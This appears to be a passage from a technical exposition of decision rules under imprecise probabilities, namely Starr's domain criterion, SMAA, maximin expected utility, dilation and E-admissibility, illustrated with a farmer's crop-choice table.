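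### How often an act is best, and by how much

If the farmer finds every distribution in the credal set equally plausible, an act's share is the probability that it is best under the true distribution. Planting C would then have about an even chance of matching what the farmer would do on learning the exact probabilities. The rule is attractive to someone who will have to defend the choice later, perhaps to partners whose beliefs could lie anywhere in the triangle, because the share is the fraction of those beliefs that would support the choice.

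The rule also avoids some faults of the classical ones. It needs no weight for optimism, and it uses every utility, including B's 7 in an average season, which Hurwicz's rule ignores. A wet-season payment to all landowners does not change its choice, because the borders depend only on differences between acts.

However, the act that is best for the largest share of distributions may not do best on average. If all distributions are equally plausible, the act that does best on average is the one with the highest expected utility at the centre of the triangle, which is the act the equal-probabilities rule chooses. Both rules select C on the original table, but they can disagree because an act's share does not depend on how much better it is than the other acts.

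With only two acts, the disagreement is small. Any straight line through the centre of gravity of a flat convex region leaves at least 4/9 of the area on each side. So if one of two acts is best over more than 5/9 of the credal set, it also has the higher expected utility at its centre. With more states this minimum share is smaller, but always above 0.36. B's 53.5 per cent in the third row of the table is just short of 5/9, and at the centre of that region B leads C by only 0.15.

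With more acts there is no such guarantee. Suppose the rent for the field rises from 4 to 6.5. Of the four acts, renting (S) now has the highest guaranteed utility, the highest average (6.5 against 6.33 for C) and the smallest maximum regret (5.5). Maximin, minimax regret and equal probabilities would therefore all favour renting. But S is best only where no crop is worth more than 6.5, which is 13.5 per cent of the triangle, while C is best in 43.8 per cent. Starr's rule ranks S last. At a rent of 6, S would have no domain, although it would guarantee twice as much as B or C.

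S does badly because it is a close second in most places, and the rule counts only the area where an option is best. If the farmer's utilities are rough, small margins mean little, which could be a defense of the rule, but the borders, and therefore the areas, are also uncertain.

### Near copies and split states

The six properties used earlier to compare the classical rules show where else the rule is weak:

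| Property | Domain criterion | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelling the states changes nothing | Yes | The areas stay the same |
| An act that is better in every state ranks higher | In part | A dominated act has no domain, but neither may the act that dominates it |
| Removing an unchosen act changes nothing | No | Its domain passes to other acts |
| The same bonus for every act in one state changes nothing | Yes | The differences between acts stay the same |
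| Splitting a state in two changes nothing | No | The set of distributions gains a dimension |
| Mixing two equally good acts never gives a worse one | No | A mixed act is best only where both acts tie |

Each of the four classical rules fully satisfies at least four of these properties, while the domain criterion satisfies two. Its most serious failures in practice are that its choice can change when an unchosen act is added or removed, or when a state is split.

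Suppose the seed merchant offers a new variety of C, worth 2.97 in a dry season, 6.02 in an average one and 10 in a wet one. Hardly any farmer would care which variety to plant. The new one is better than C when the probability of a dry season is less than two thirds that of an average season, so the two varieties divide C's old domain. C's share falls to 24.6 per cent and the new variety gets 25.6, so the criterion now selects B, which has 26.0. It would still select B if the differences between the varieties were a thousand times smaller, because the border between their domains would be in the same place.

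The same thing happens in elections where each voter names one candidate and two similar candidates split the vote. The farmer would choose B from five acts, but C from four that include B. Arrow and Hurwicz's first axiom, as *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* presents it, rules out such reversals.

A similar rule for known probabilities, which selects the act most likely to turn out best, has the same difficulty. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, give an example in which three states have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the choice is between an act worth (2, 2, 5) in these states and one worth (3, 3, 3), the first is better with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4. Adding a third act worth (1, 2, 6) reduces the first act's probability of being best to zero and leaves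 the second's at 0.4, which reverses their ranking.

Comparing acts two at a time prevents vote-splitting. C is better than B over 51.0 per cent of the triangle, better than A over 67.2 per cent and better than S over 95.2 per cent. It is also better than its near copy over 60 per cent, so it wins all its comparisons whether or not the merchant stocks the new variety. But pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. Suppose three acts are worth (1, 1, 4), (3, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 2). The first is better than the second when p1 is below 1/3, the second is better than the third when p2 is below 1/3, and the third is better than the first when p3 is below 1/3. Each condition holds over 5/9 of the triangle, so each act beats one rival and loses to the other.

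The farmer could also choose the kind of crop first and the variety afterwards. This works for seeds because crops and varieties already have names, but there is no general rule for how similar two acts must be to count as one.

Splitting a state can change the choice even if the acts stay the same. Suppose the farmer again distinguishes dry seasons with a windy spring from dry seasons with a calm one, with the same utilities in both. With four states, the distributions fill a tetrahedron. There are more ways to divide a high probability of a dry season between the two kinds than a low one, so distributions with a high probability take up more of the volume. The average probability of a dry season rises from 1/3 to 1/2. A's share rises from 23.8 to 48.1 per cent, C's falls to 28.3 and B's to 23.6, and the farmer plants A.

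One could require the farmer to merge states whenever each act has the same utility in all of them, which would restore the original three. But if one crop's utility were 0.01 higher in calm springs, the states could not be merged, and the rule would choose A again. Near copies of states therefore cause the same problem for the rule as near copies of acts.

Comparing acts without measuring areas avoids the problem. In *How to Make an Action Better*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2024) study when a change to an act makes it more attractive against a rival. They count the change as an improvement if, whatever the person's aversion to risk, the new version is preferred to the rival under every belief that favoured the old version. This depends only on whether one set of beliefs lies inside another, so it doesn't matter how finely the states are divided. For example, raising C's utility in any season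 can only extend C's domain. But the domains of A, B and C do not lie inside one another, so a test of this kind cannot choose between them. Ranking different acts by their domains requires measuring the domains, and any measure gives some beliefs more weight than others.

### Volumes with many states

With three states the domains are flat and a farmer can work out their areas by hand. With ten they are nine-dimensional solids, and an exact calculation has to cut each one into pieces, whose number grows rapidly with the number of states. It is easier to draw distributions at random and count how often each act is best. For three states, two random numbers between 0 and 1 cut the interval into three parts, and the lengths of the parts are the probabilities. This makes every distribution in the triangle equally likely, and the same method works for any number of states.

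Tervonen (2007), in *New directions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, gives the number of draws needed to estimate a share to within A, with 95 per cent confidence, as

1.96² / (4 × A²).

An estimate within one percentage point takes 9,604 draws. This number does not depend on how many states there are, although each draw takes longer when there are more. Telling two options apart takes more draws when they are nearly tied. The farmer's B and the new variety of C are less than half a point apart, and an accuracy of a tenth of a point takes 960,400 draws.

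Partial knowledge of the probabilities need not add much computation. If the farmer knows only the order of likelihood, a computer can sort each random draw into that order instead of rejecting draws that don't fit. For lower bounds, it gives every state its minimum probability and distributes the rest at random. Upper bounds take more computation because the computer has to reject draws that exceed them. With the farmer's bounds of 0.2 to 0.45, 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.4, it keeps about 43 per cent of the draws.

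### The same idea for uncertain weights

Measuring volumes was used more for choosing between options that differ on several criteria, where the weights of the criteria replace probabilities. Charnetski and Soland (1978), in *Multiple‐attribute decision making with partial information*, consider people who can rank the weights but cannot put numbers on them. The ranking leaves a set of possible weights, and their "comparative hypervolume criterion" compares options by how much of this set makes each one the best. A 1977 report of theirs includes a section on estimating the volumes by random draws.

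In a companion paper, Charnetski and Soland (1979) suppose that every set of weights in the region is equally likely to be the appropriate one, and develop a criterion that uses expected values instead of volumes. To choose between the two criteria, the user must decide whether the size of the margins between options matters. At the higher rent, the farmer would rent out the field under an expected-value criterion and plant C under a volume criterion.

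In 1998, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen's *SMAA* put the volumes to a different use. It introduced stochastic multiobjective acceptability analysis, which works out what preferences would make each option best, instead of asking people for theirs, and reports how much of the range of possible weights those preferences cover. The method suits groups that disagree about what matters. Lahdelma and Salminen's *SMAA-2* (2001) extended it to calculate how often each option comes second, third and so on. *SMAA-2* cites Charnetski and Soland's 1978 paper but nothing by Starr, and Tervonen describes Charnetski's work, which began with a 1973 thesis, as the first of the similar approaches before SMAA. The documented origins of SMAA are therefore in Charnetski's work and not Starr's, although the calculation is the same.

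On the farmer's original table, with probabilities in place of weights, the full set of shares is:

| Act | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 23.8% | 10.6% | 19.0% | 46.7% |
| B | 26.1% | 66.4% | 7.5% | 0% |
| C | 50.1% | 18.0% | 27.1% | 4.8% |
| S | 0% | 5.0% | 46.4% | 48.6% |

B does much better when all positions are counted than when only first places are. It is best or second best over 92.5 per cent of the triangle and never worst. Its average position is 1.81, slightly better than C's 1.87. A farmer who saw the whole table might well plant B, although Starr's rule selects C.

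SMAA also gives the centre of each option's domain, which describes a typical person who would favour that option. The centre is about (0.67, 0.15, 0.17) for A, (0.30, 0.57, 0.13) for B and (0.19, 0.30, 0.52) for C. The farmer could ask which of these three outlooks seems most like the local weather. Tervonen says such figures are meant to give people insight into a decision, not definite answers. This modest use is easier to defend than Starr's rule, because a person who sees two nearly identical varieties with 25 per cent each can add the figures together, while the rule simply picks the option with the largest share.

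Lahdelma, Salminen and their colleagues have used the method to plan Helsinki's cargo harbour and to choose how to clean polluted soil in the city. Tervonen and two co-authors applied it to lifts for an office building with a lobby and 19 floors of 60 people each. They compared ten groups of six to eight lifts on six criteria: cost, floor space occupied, average waiting time, average journey time, the percentage of waits over 60 seconds and the percentage of journeys over 120 seconds. A simulator produced the times from 21 versions of a whole day's traffic, about 11,500 passengers, with volumes between 80 and 120 per cent of the forecast.

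This case had the same difficulty as the farmer's split seasons. The four measures of time rose and fell almost together, so they effectively counted one criterion, quality of service, four times. If all weights for the six criteria are equally likely, these four get two thirds of the total weight on average. The study therefore set a minimum weight of 0.1 each for cost and floor space, which by the same arithmetic reduces the average for service to 53 per cent. The correction is sensible, but much depends on an analyst noticing that several criteria are really one. From 100,000 draws, the analysis eliminated half of the ten designs, found four good candidates among the rest, and recommended one of them as a compromise.

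Weights, unlike probabilities, can apply to values on different scales. The farmer's utilities are on one scale in every season, but cost and waiting time must be put on a common scale before they can be added. A common method gives the worst available option 0 on each criterion and the best one 1. Tervonen warns that a new option can then move these end points and change the shares of all the others.

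### Counting the futures that are good enough

In environmental planning, "Starr's domain criterion" now often means a different rule. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares ways of judging plans for water supply and flood protection when nobody can say how likely different futures are. It credits the criterion to Starr's 1963 book and defines it as the share of possible futures in which a plan meets a minimum standard of performance set by the planner. In practice, planners often simulate scenarios and count those in which the plan meets the standard.

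This version compares each plan with a standard, whereas the rule described above compares the plans with one another. Near copies are no longer a problem, because a second plan that meets the standard doesn't count against the first. The choice now depends on the standard. If the farmer needs a utility of at least 4 and treats the seasons as three scenarios, S passes in all three, B and C in two and A in one. With a standard of 7, B passes in two seasons, A and C in one and S in none. Margins still make no difference, so a plan that just misses the standard counts the same as one that falls far below it.

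McPhail and colleagues recommend the domain criterion when a problem has a natural standard, as with a city that must not run out of water, where supply either meets demand or does not. In other problems, someone has to invent a standard. Partly for that reason, *How robust is a robust policy?*, which tests five measures on a model of Europe's energy system, leaves out all measures that need one. Counting scenarios also brings back the problem of splitting states, because a planner who simulates more versions of a drought gives droughts more influence on the result.

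### Measuring a domain by its width

Jansen and colleagues suggest two ways of measuring a domain's size without calculating its volume. They picture the credal set as the opinions of a committee of experts, and ask how far the experts could disagree and still all think the same act best. They cite neither Starr nor Charnetski and Soland, so this idea too seems to have arisen independently.

The maximal extent is the greatest distance between two distributions in the act's domain, where the distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one state. The uniform extent of a single distribution is the largest amount by which the probability of any state could rise or fall, with the other states sharing the offsetting change equally, without another act becoming better.

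Jansen and colleagues give an example with two states. The first act is worth 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the second act is worth 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The probability of the first state lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The first act is best from 0.5 to 0.8, so its maximal extent is 0.3. The second is best from 0.3 to 0.5, so its maximal extent is 0.2. The uniform extents are half as large, 0.15 and 0.1. Jansen and colleagues say that one could argue for the first act on these grounds. With only two states, a domain is an interval and its volume is its length, so Starr's rule also favors the first act.

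With three states the measures diverge. For the farmer who knows nothing about the seasons, they are:

| Act | Share of the triangle | Maximal extent | Uniform extent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 23.8% | 0.525 | 0.167 |
| B | 26.1% | 0.838 | 0.144 |
| C | 50.1% | 0.875 | 0.233 |

C ranks first on all three measures, but the order of A and B depends on the measure. B's domain is long and narrow, so its maximal extent is close to C's although its area is only about half as large. A's domain is more compact and has a larger uniform extent than B's. Jansen and colleagues recommend looking at both extents, since the maximal extent can be too optimistic and the uniform extent too pessimistic.

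Linear programming finds both extents exactly, however many states there are, which is an advantage over volumes. The maximal extent requires one programme per state and the uniform extent only one in total. But the extents share the domain's weaknesses. Adding the near copy of C reduces C's uniform extent from 0.233 to 0.167, level with A's, and neither extent reflects how much better the best act is.

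Jansen and colleagues' longer example has ten stocks and five economic scenarios, with bounds on the probability of each scenario. Only stocks 7 and 9 are best under at least one distribution that fits the bounds. The maximal extent is 0.152 for stock 7 and 0.2 for stock 9, while the uniform extent is 0.025 for each, so stock 9 ranks higher on the first measure and the two tie on the second. Stock 8 has no domain, because stock 7 or stock 9 always has a higher expected payoff. However, its lowest expected payoff over the credal set is the highest of the ten, and it comes very close to being best. They say one could argue for it over stocks 7 and 9.

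## Maximin expected utility over a set of probabilities

Maximin expected utility is the rule that selects stock 8 in that example. It selects the act whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Statisticians call it Γ-maximin, where Γ is the set of distributions, and others call it MaxEmin.

If the farmer knows nothing, the set includes certainty about each season, so an act's lowest expected utility is its lowest utility and the rule is Wald's maximin. If the farmer knows the probabilities exactly, the set has one member and the rule is ordinary expected utility. Most cases lie in between:

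| What the farmer knows | A | B | C | S | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | S |
| Dry at least as likely as average, and wet at most 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Dry 0.2 to 0.45, average 0.2 to 0.5, wet 0.1 to 0.4 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 5.05 | 4 | B |
| Dry at least as likely as average, and average as wet | 4.67 | 6 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Each season has a probability of 1/3 | 4.67 | 6 | 6.33 | 4 | C |

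The figures are lower bounds on expected utility, and the actual harvest can fall below them. A farmer who knows the ranking and plants B has an expected utility of at least 6, but still gets 3 if the season is wet.

The rule agrees with Fishburn's test whenever the test ranks two acts, because an act with higher expected utility under every distribution in the set also has a higher minimum. When the test does not rank them, the rule compares each act's expected utility under its own worst distribution, which may differ between the acts. With the ranking, B's worst case is three equally likely seasons, where B is worth 6 and C is worth 6.33. The farmer still chooses B, because C's worst case is a certain dry season, when C is worth only 3.

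### A best guess and a guarantee

Several people arrived at the rule, or something close to it, for different reasons. The earliest, Hodges and Lehmann, wanted to make Wald's maximin less extreme. In *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (1952), they start from the fact that a statistician usually has some experience to go on, even if it is not enough for firm probabilities. They propose keeping only the procedures whose worst case is within a fixed amount of the best guarantee available, then choosing the one that does best on average under a guessed distribution.

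Suppose the farmer guesses that the seasons are equally likely. S has the best guarantee, 4. If the farmer will give up less than 1 unit of it, only S passes the first step. If the farmer will give up 1 unit, B and C also pass, and C has the highest average.

One can also combine the guess and the guarantee in a single score. With a weight w between 0 and 1 on the guess, an act's score is

w × expected utility under the guess + (1 − w) × lowest utility.

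The scores are 4.67w for A, 3 + 3w for B, 3 + 3.33w for C and 4 for S:

| Weight on the guess | A | B | C | S | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | S |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 4 | 4 | C or S |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 | 4 | C |
| 1 | 4.67 | 6 | 6.33 | 4 | C |

If the farmer refuses to let a random draw choose the crop, S is best until the weight reaches 0.3, and C is best from there on. If the farmer accepts draws, S is never best. For weights below about 0.49, the best choice is then the draw among A, B and C that guarantees 6.025. Between about 0.49 and about 0.94, it is a draw that selects B with probability 7/12 and C with probability 5/12. Above about 0.94, it is C alone.

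This score looks like a compromise between two rules, but it is maximin expected utility over a smaller set. Take every distribution of the form

w × guess + (1 − w) × q,

where q can be any distribution at all. An act's expected utility under such a mixture is w times its expected utility under the guess, plus 1 − w times its expected utility under q. The lowest value occurs when q puts all its probability on the act's worst state, and that value is exactly the score. Statisticians call this a contaminated set, because each member is the guess with a share of something else mixed in.

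For the farmer, a weight of 0.3 gives a set with corners at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). This set is a smaller copy of the probability triangle, with 49 per cent of its area, and contains every distribution that gives each season a probability of at least 0.1. At the first corner, C is worth 2.4 + 0.6 + 1 = 4, the same as S. So a farmer who doesn't use the Hodges–Lehmann rule, but is sure that each season has a probability of at least 0.1, would also be indifferent between C and S.

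### Ellsberg's version

Ellsberg drew heavily on Hodges and Lehmann to explain the urn choices, but with a change. The lowest expected utility is now over the distributions that still seem reasonable, instead of over all of them, and the weight measures the person's confidence in the guess. (Ellsberg credits Hurwicz with a similar principle, published as an abstract in 1951, which lacked the best guess and the confidence weight.)

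In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, suppose a win is worth 6 units of utility, the guess is a third for each colour and the weight on the guess is one quarter. A bet on red has an expected utility of 2 whatever the mix of black and yellow, so it scores 2. A bet on black has an expected utility of 2 under the guess and 0 at worst, so it scores 0.5. "Red or yellow" scores 2.5 and "black or yellow" scores 4. So the person prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", the pattern that no single distribution can explain. Maximin gives the same scores over a credal set in which the probability of black ranges from 1/12 to 7/12.

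If a sample from the urn raises the weight to three quarters, the scores become 2, 1.5, 3.5 and 4. The preferences are the same but weaker, and they fade to indifference as the weight approaches 1.

Ellsberg reports that many people would still rather draw from the urn with the known mix when it holds 49 red balls and 51 black ones, but that they switch at some point as the known odds worsen. This is a reason not to use the full range of possibilities without a best guess, because someone who did so would give a bet on the unknown urn no value and would prefer an urn known to hold a single red ball in a hundred. A person who switches when the known urn has 40 red balls acts as if the lowest probability of red in the unknown urn were 0.4, which means a weight of 0.8 on a guess of one half.

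Ellsberg imagines a defender of Savage's axioms complaining that the rule counts the worst cases twice, because the best guess already allows for them. He replies that the guess rests on little evidence, and that the rule leads people to choose acts that do reasonably well whichever distribution is right. He calls this behaviour conservative rather than pessimistic, because these people don't expect the worst. He also admits that the rule favours familiar choices over new ones whose odds nobody knows well, which some will dislike. The farmer's rent is a choice of this kind.

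### Choosing the set first

Edward Kofler and Günter Menges's 1976 book on decisions with incomplete information deals with "linear partial information", meaning anything a person can express as linear inequalities among probabilities, such as the farmer's bounds or ranking. As in their later paper on forecasting, the cautious choice is found by applying Wald's maximin to the table of corners, which is the same as applying maximin expected utility to the original table. This argument needs no best guess, but it assumes that complete ignorance remains once the person has stated everything they know.

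Some distributions in the set have better evidence behind them than others. In 1982 the Swedish philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin therefore proposed that a person first discard the distributions that are not reliable enough, and then apply maximin expected utility to the rest. How much reliability to demand depends on how much risk the person is willing to take.

They illustrate this with a woman who may bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and expects an even contest. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she has heard that one player is far better than the other, but not which. A single probability of one half for each player would fit all three matches, although her evidence differs between them. For the first match, only probabilities close to one half are reliable, so a bet at even odds looks acceptable.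 For the other two, the reliable probabilities may be spread so widely that she should refuse to bet on either player.

The cut-off can decide the choice. If the farmer considers a distribution unreliable when it gives some season less than a 0.1 chance, C and S both have a lowest expected utility of 4. With a cut-off of 0.05, C's lowest expected utility is 3.5 and the farmer rents out the field. With a cut-off of 0.15, it is 4.5 and the farmer plants C. Distributions just inside the cut-off count fully and those just outside it are ignored, so a small difference in reliability can have a large effect. Ellsberg's weight avoids this sudden jump, but only for a person who has a best guess.

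### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

These proposals start with beliefs and recommend choices. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked in the other direction in 1989. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, ask which preferences between acts are the preferences of someone who follows the rule. Their acts lead to lotteries with known odds, so it makes sense to mix two acts by tossing a coin. They prove that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms below exactly when some utility scale and some closed, convex set of distributions represent them by maximin expected utility. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members.)

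| Axiom | What it requires | What a person must give up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete and transitive ranking | The person can rank any two acts, and the rankings fit together | Leaving B and C unranked |
| Continuity | No advantage is so important that a large enough gain elsewhere could never outweigh it | Using the guarantee first and the average only to break ties |
| Monotonicity | An act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | Very little |
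| Uncertainty aversion | Mixing two equally good acts never gives a worse one | Preferring an unknown urn to a known one |
| Certainty-independence | Mixing two acts with the same sure outcome does not change their order | Being more cautious when the stakes are higher |

The last column is an interpretation, but it follows from what each axiom requires. If people are not indifferent between all the options, the set of distributions is also unique.

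Ordinary expected utility would follow if the last axiom allowed the third act to be anything. Gilboa and Schmeidler require it to be constant, because mixing with an act that varies can reverse a preference. Under the farmer's bounds, B guarantees 5.6 and C guarantees 5.05. A coin toss between B and the constant act S guarantees 4.8, and one between C and S guarantees 4.525, so the order stays the same, as the axiom requires. But a toss between B and A guarantees only 4.4, while one between C and A guarantees 5. The order reverses because A does badly in wet seasons, when C does well and B does not, so C protects the farmer against the distributions under which A does worst.

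Uncertainty aversion also concerns this kind of protection. A coin toss between B and C guarantees 6.05 under the bounds, more than either crop guarantees alone. Critics such as Sinn regard preferring the toss as an error, since expected utility would never value it above the better of the two crops. But the toss has known odds, and it reduces the farmer's exposure to the probabilities of the seasons, which are not known exactly.

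Uncertainty aversion excludes some of the people Ellsberg questioned. A small minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, and such a person would prefer either bet on it to tossing a coin to choose between the two bets, which fixes the chance of winning at one half. Certainty-independence fits badly with Ellsberg's explanation. The cautious person in Ellsberg's dialogue would follow the best guess "if we were betting with pennies" but wants more protection when the stakes are important. Mixing both acts with a sure outcome only shrinks the stakes, so under the axiom someone who would take the risky act for pennies must also take it for a fortune, if both sets of stakes are measured in utility.

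The set in the theorem may reflect a person's caution as well as what they know, so two farmers with the same records could have different sets. The theorem identifies the axioms that someone who recommends the rule has to defend, but it does not show that anyone ought to accept them. The axiom that a person can rank every pair of options is as open to dispute as the others.

### What a perfect forecast is worth

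For someone with exact probabilities, free information can never lower expected utility, because the person can always ignore it. This conclusion needs more care with a set of probabilities. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* defines the value of information for a given rule as how much the rule's score rises when the person can wait for the information before choosing.

With a perfect forecast, the farmer would plant A in a dry season, B in an average one and C in a wet one, for utilities of 12, 7 and 10. The lowest expected utility within the farmer's bounds would then be 8.9, at (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Without the forecast, the best guarantee is 5.6, from planting B, and it occurs at a different distribution, (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The forecast is therefore worth 3.3. If the farmer calculated the forecast's value in the ordinary way for each distribution within the bounds, the results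 would range from 2.2 to 4.25.

The paper proves that the minimum of such a range always occurs at a corner of the credal set, though the maximum may occur inside it. It also proves that the value of perfect information under the maximin rule is never below this range but can be above its maximum. Its example has two acts, worth (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a person who knows nothing about the two states. Each act guarantees only −1 and perfect information guarantees 1, so the information is worth 2 under the rule. Under any single distribution it is worth at most 1. If the person can toss a coin to choose between the acts, they can guarantee an expected value of 0, which reduces the value of the information under the rule to 1.

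In a larger example, a health service compares standard care with a drug that makes chemotherapy patients less likely to need hospital treatment for side effects. Under the reference distribution, perfect information is worth about £329 per patient. The evidence does not settle the assumptions about the drug's effect and the other risks. Twelve combinations of these assumptions, and all mixtures of them, give values from £84 to £514. Under maximin expected utility, the value is about £189. If research were worthwhile only above £250 per patient, it would be justified under the reference distribution but not under maximin expected utility.

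### Turning down free information

Perfect information always has a value of at least zero under the rule, but imperfect information can cause trouble. Suppose that the chance of a dry season is known to be one half. A new crop is worth 10 in a dry season and 0 otherwise, and the rent is still worth 4. A forecaster is about to announce "dry" or "not dry", each with a chance of one half. The farmer has no idea how good the forecaster is, so the chance r that the forecast is right could be anything from 0 to 1. The farmer has four plans:

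| Plan | Expected utility | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plant whatever the forecast | 5 | 5 |
| Rent whatever the forecast | 4 | 4 |
| Plant only after "dry" | 2 + 5r | 2 |
| Plant only after "not dry" | 7 − 5r | 2 |

The best plan is to plant regardless of the forecast, but the farmer abandons it after either announcement. If the forecaster announces "dry", the chance of a dry season becomes r, which could be 0, so planting guarantees nothing and the farmer rents out the field. If the forecaster announces "not dry", the chance becomes 1 − r, which could also be 0, so the farmer again rents out the field.

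A farmer who foresees this can expect 5 without the forecast and 4 with it, and so should pay up to 1 unit not to hear it. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has long raised objections of this kind to the rule. A farmer with an exact value for r would never pay to avoid the forecast, because at r = 0.5 it changes nothing, and at any other value the farmer could use it to do at least as well.

The trouble arises because hearing the forecast changes each distribution in the set. Before the forecast, every distribution gives a dry season a probability of one half, but afterwards they disagree completely. Statisticians call this widening "dilation". By contrast, if the farmer learns a new bound on the probabilities, the set shrinks, so no act's guarantee can fall.

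### Keeping to a plan

One reply is that the farmer should choose a plan in advance and carry it out. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* proves that information never has a negative value under maximin expected utility if the available plans include those that ignore it. This is because any act available without the information can also be chosen as a plan to take that act whatever the information turns out to be, with the same minimum expected utility.

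The paper also shows that, without such plans, a free signal can be harmful. In its example, a bet wins 1 if a visible signal and a hidden state match and loses 1 otherwise, and the probability of a match could be anything from 0 to 1. Not betting guarantees 0, but someone who has to bet after one signal and refrain after the other can guarantee only −0.5. The paper points out that an organisation deciding what research to pay for can always choose not to act on the results.

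That is a good answer for an organisation that can bind itself. The farmer can also ignore the forecast, but won't want to after hearing it, because the rule then favours renting. The plan worth 5 therefore helps only someone who will follow it against their own later judgement.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* shows how demanding this can be, using minimax regret. In one example, researchers toss a fair coin to assign each patient a treatment, and 550 of 1,000 patients recover on an old treatment and 99 of 100 on a new one. The minimax-regret rule chosen before the trial scores each treatment by its number of recoveries minus half its number of patients. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule selects the old treatment, although its recovery rate is 55 per cent and the new one's is 99 per cent.

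The probabilities that would justify this choice are hard to believe. Each such distribution gives probability one to a difference of about 2.3 percentage points between the two treatments, while the trial found a difference of 44. The example is artificial, since a fair coin would almost never divide patients so unevenly, but the same disagreement occurs in real data. The paper applies the rule to an experiment in Saudi Arabia that told some men how many other men support women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed their wives up for a job-matching service, against 1 of the 16 who did not, yet the rule would withhold the information. The paper finds 18 subgroups in which the rule withholds it and an ordinary one-sided significance test would favour giving it. Since the subgroups overlap and the search covered many of them, these cases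 are weak evidence about the information's effect, but they show that the rule can be hard to accept after seeing the data.

The paper's alternative is to plan with one's later choices in mind. A person assigns exact probabilities to the possible data, decides what set of distributions to use after each result, and scores a plan by averaging the worst cases. The paper proves that a person's preferences fit this description exactly when they meet three conditions:

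1. The person acts on exact probabilities when betting on the data alone.
2. The comparison of two acts after one result does not depend on what the person would do after another.
3. After each result, the preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

A second theorem does the same for minimax regret. Such a person never wants to abandon a plan, but may still want to avoid information. The farmer would assign a chance of one half to each forecast and find that planting guarantees 0 after either one. The farmer would therefore plan to rent and keep to that plan. Renting is worth 4, but the farmer could have had 5 by never hearing the forecast.

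### When to take the worst case after the data

The worst cases after different results may also be incompatible with each other. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, considers a policy that is equally likely to do harm or good in a new place. The expected harm, if it does harm, is between 1 and 3, and so is the expected benefit if it does good. The decision maker also believes the two are equal, so the expected effect of approving the policy is exactly zero.

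A study elsewhere identifies the direction of the effect correctly with probability 0.9. If t is the common size of the harm and the benefit, the expected effect is −0.8t after a bad result and 0.8t after a good one. The worst case is −2.4 after a bad result, when t is 3, and 0.8 after a good one, when t is 1. The two results are equally likely, so the worst cases average −0.8. Approving the policy whatever the study finds now ranks below rejecting it, although its expected effect is zero for every value of t. The calculation sets t to 3 after a bad result and 1 after a good one, which implies an expected harm of 2.8 and an expected benefit of 1.2 and so contradicts the belief that the two are equal.

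Lim proves when this cannot happen, for sets in which every distribution gives the same probabilities to the data. States that the data can never tell apart form a group. The averaged sets of updated distributions reproduce the original set if and only if the probability of each group is fixed and the distribution within one group can vary without restricting the distribution in any other. Lim concludes that people should take the worst case after the data only under these conditions. Even then, the choice may be more cautious than the best plan made in advance. Lim accepts this caution because it does not bring in beliefs about states that the person had ruled out.

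The farmer's set does not meet the condition. A forecast of "dry" groups a dry season correctly forecast with another season wrongly forecast. A forecast of "not dry" groups a dry season wrongly forecast with another season correctly forecast. The same r governs both groups, so their distributions cannot vary separately. If they could, the forecaster might always be wrong when saying "dry" and always right when saying "not dry". Planting would then guarantee 0 before the forecast as well as after it, and the farmer would rent from the start. The change of plan would disappear, but only because the farmer had given up the one known probability, the even chance of a dry season.

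## Maximality and E-admissibility: keeping several acts

Maximin expected utility gives the farmer a crop to plant however thin the evidence is. Three other rules only drop acts, and may leave several for the farmer to choose among. The statistician Matthias Troffaes compares them in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*:

- Interval dominance drops an act if its highest expected utility over the credal set is below another act's lowest.
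- Maximality drops an act if some other single act has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.
- E-admissibility drops an act unless it has the highest expected utility, alone or tied, under at least one distribution in the set.

Levi introduced E-admissibility in 1974 (the E stands for expectation), though Troffaes also finds the idea in a 1952 article by Good. Peter Walley set out maximality in a 1991 book on statistical reasoning with imprecise probabilities. For interval dominance, Troffaes cites a 2003 paper on diagnosing dementia. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) lists maximality, E-admissibility and maximin expected utility as the principal rules for acting on a credal set.

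### Which acts the farmer keeps

Applied to the farmer's table, the rules give these results:

| What the farmer knows | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | A, B, C, S | A, B, C, S | A, B, C |
| Dry at least as likely as average, and average as wet | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| The same order, with gaps of at least 0.1 | A, B | A, B | A, B |
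| Dry 0.2 to 0.45, average 0.2 to 0.5, wet 0.1 to 0.4 | A, B, C | B, C | B, C |
| Each season has a probability of 1/3 | C | C | C |

In the row with bounds, interval dominance keeps A because A's highest expected utility, 6.3, is above B's lowest, 5.6, but maximality drops A because B passes Fishburn's test against it.

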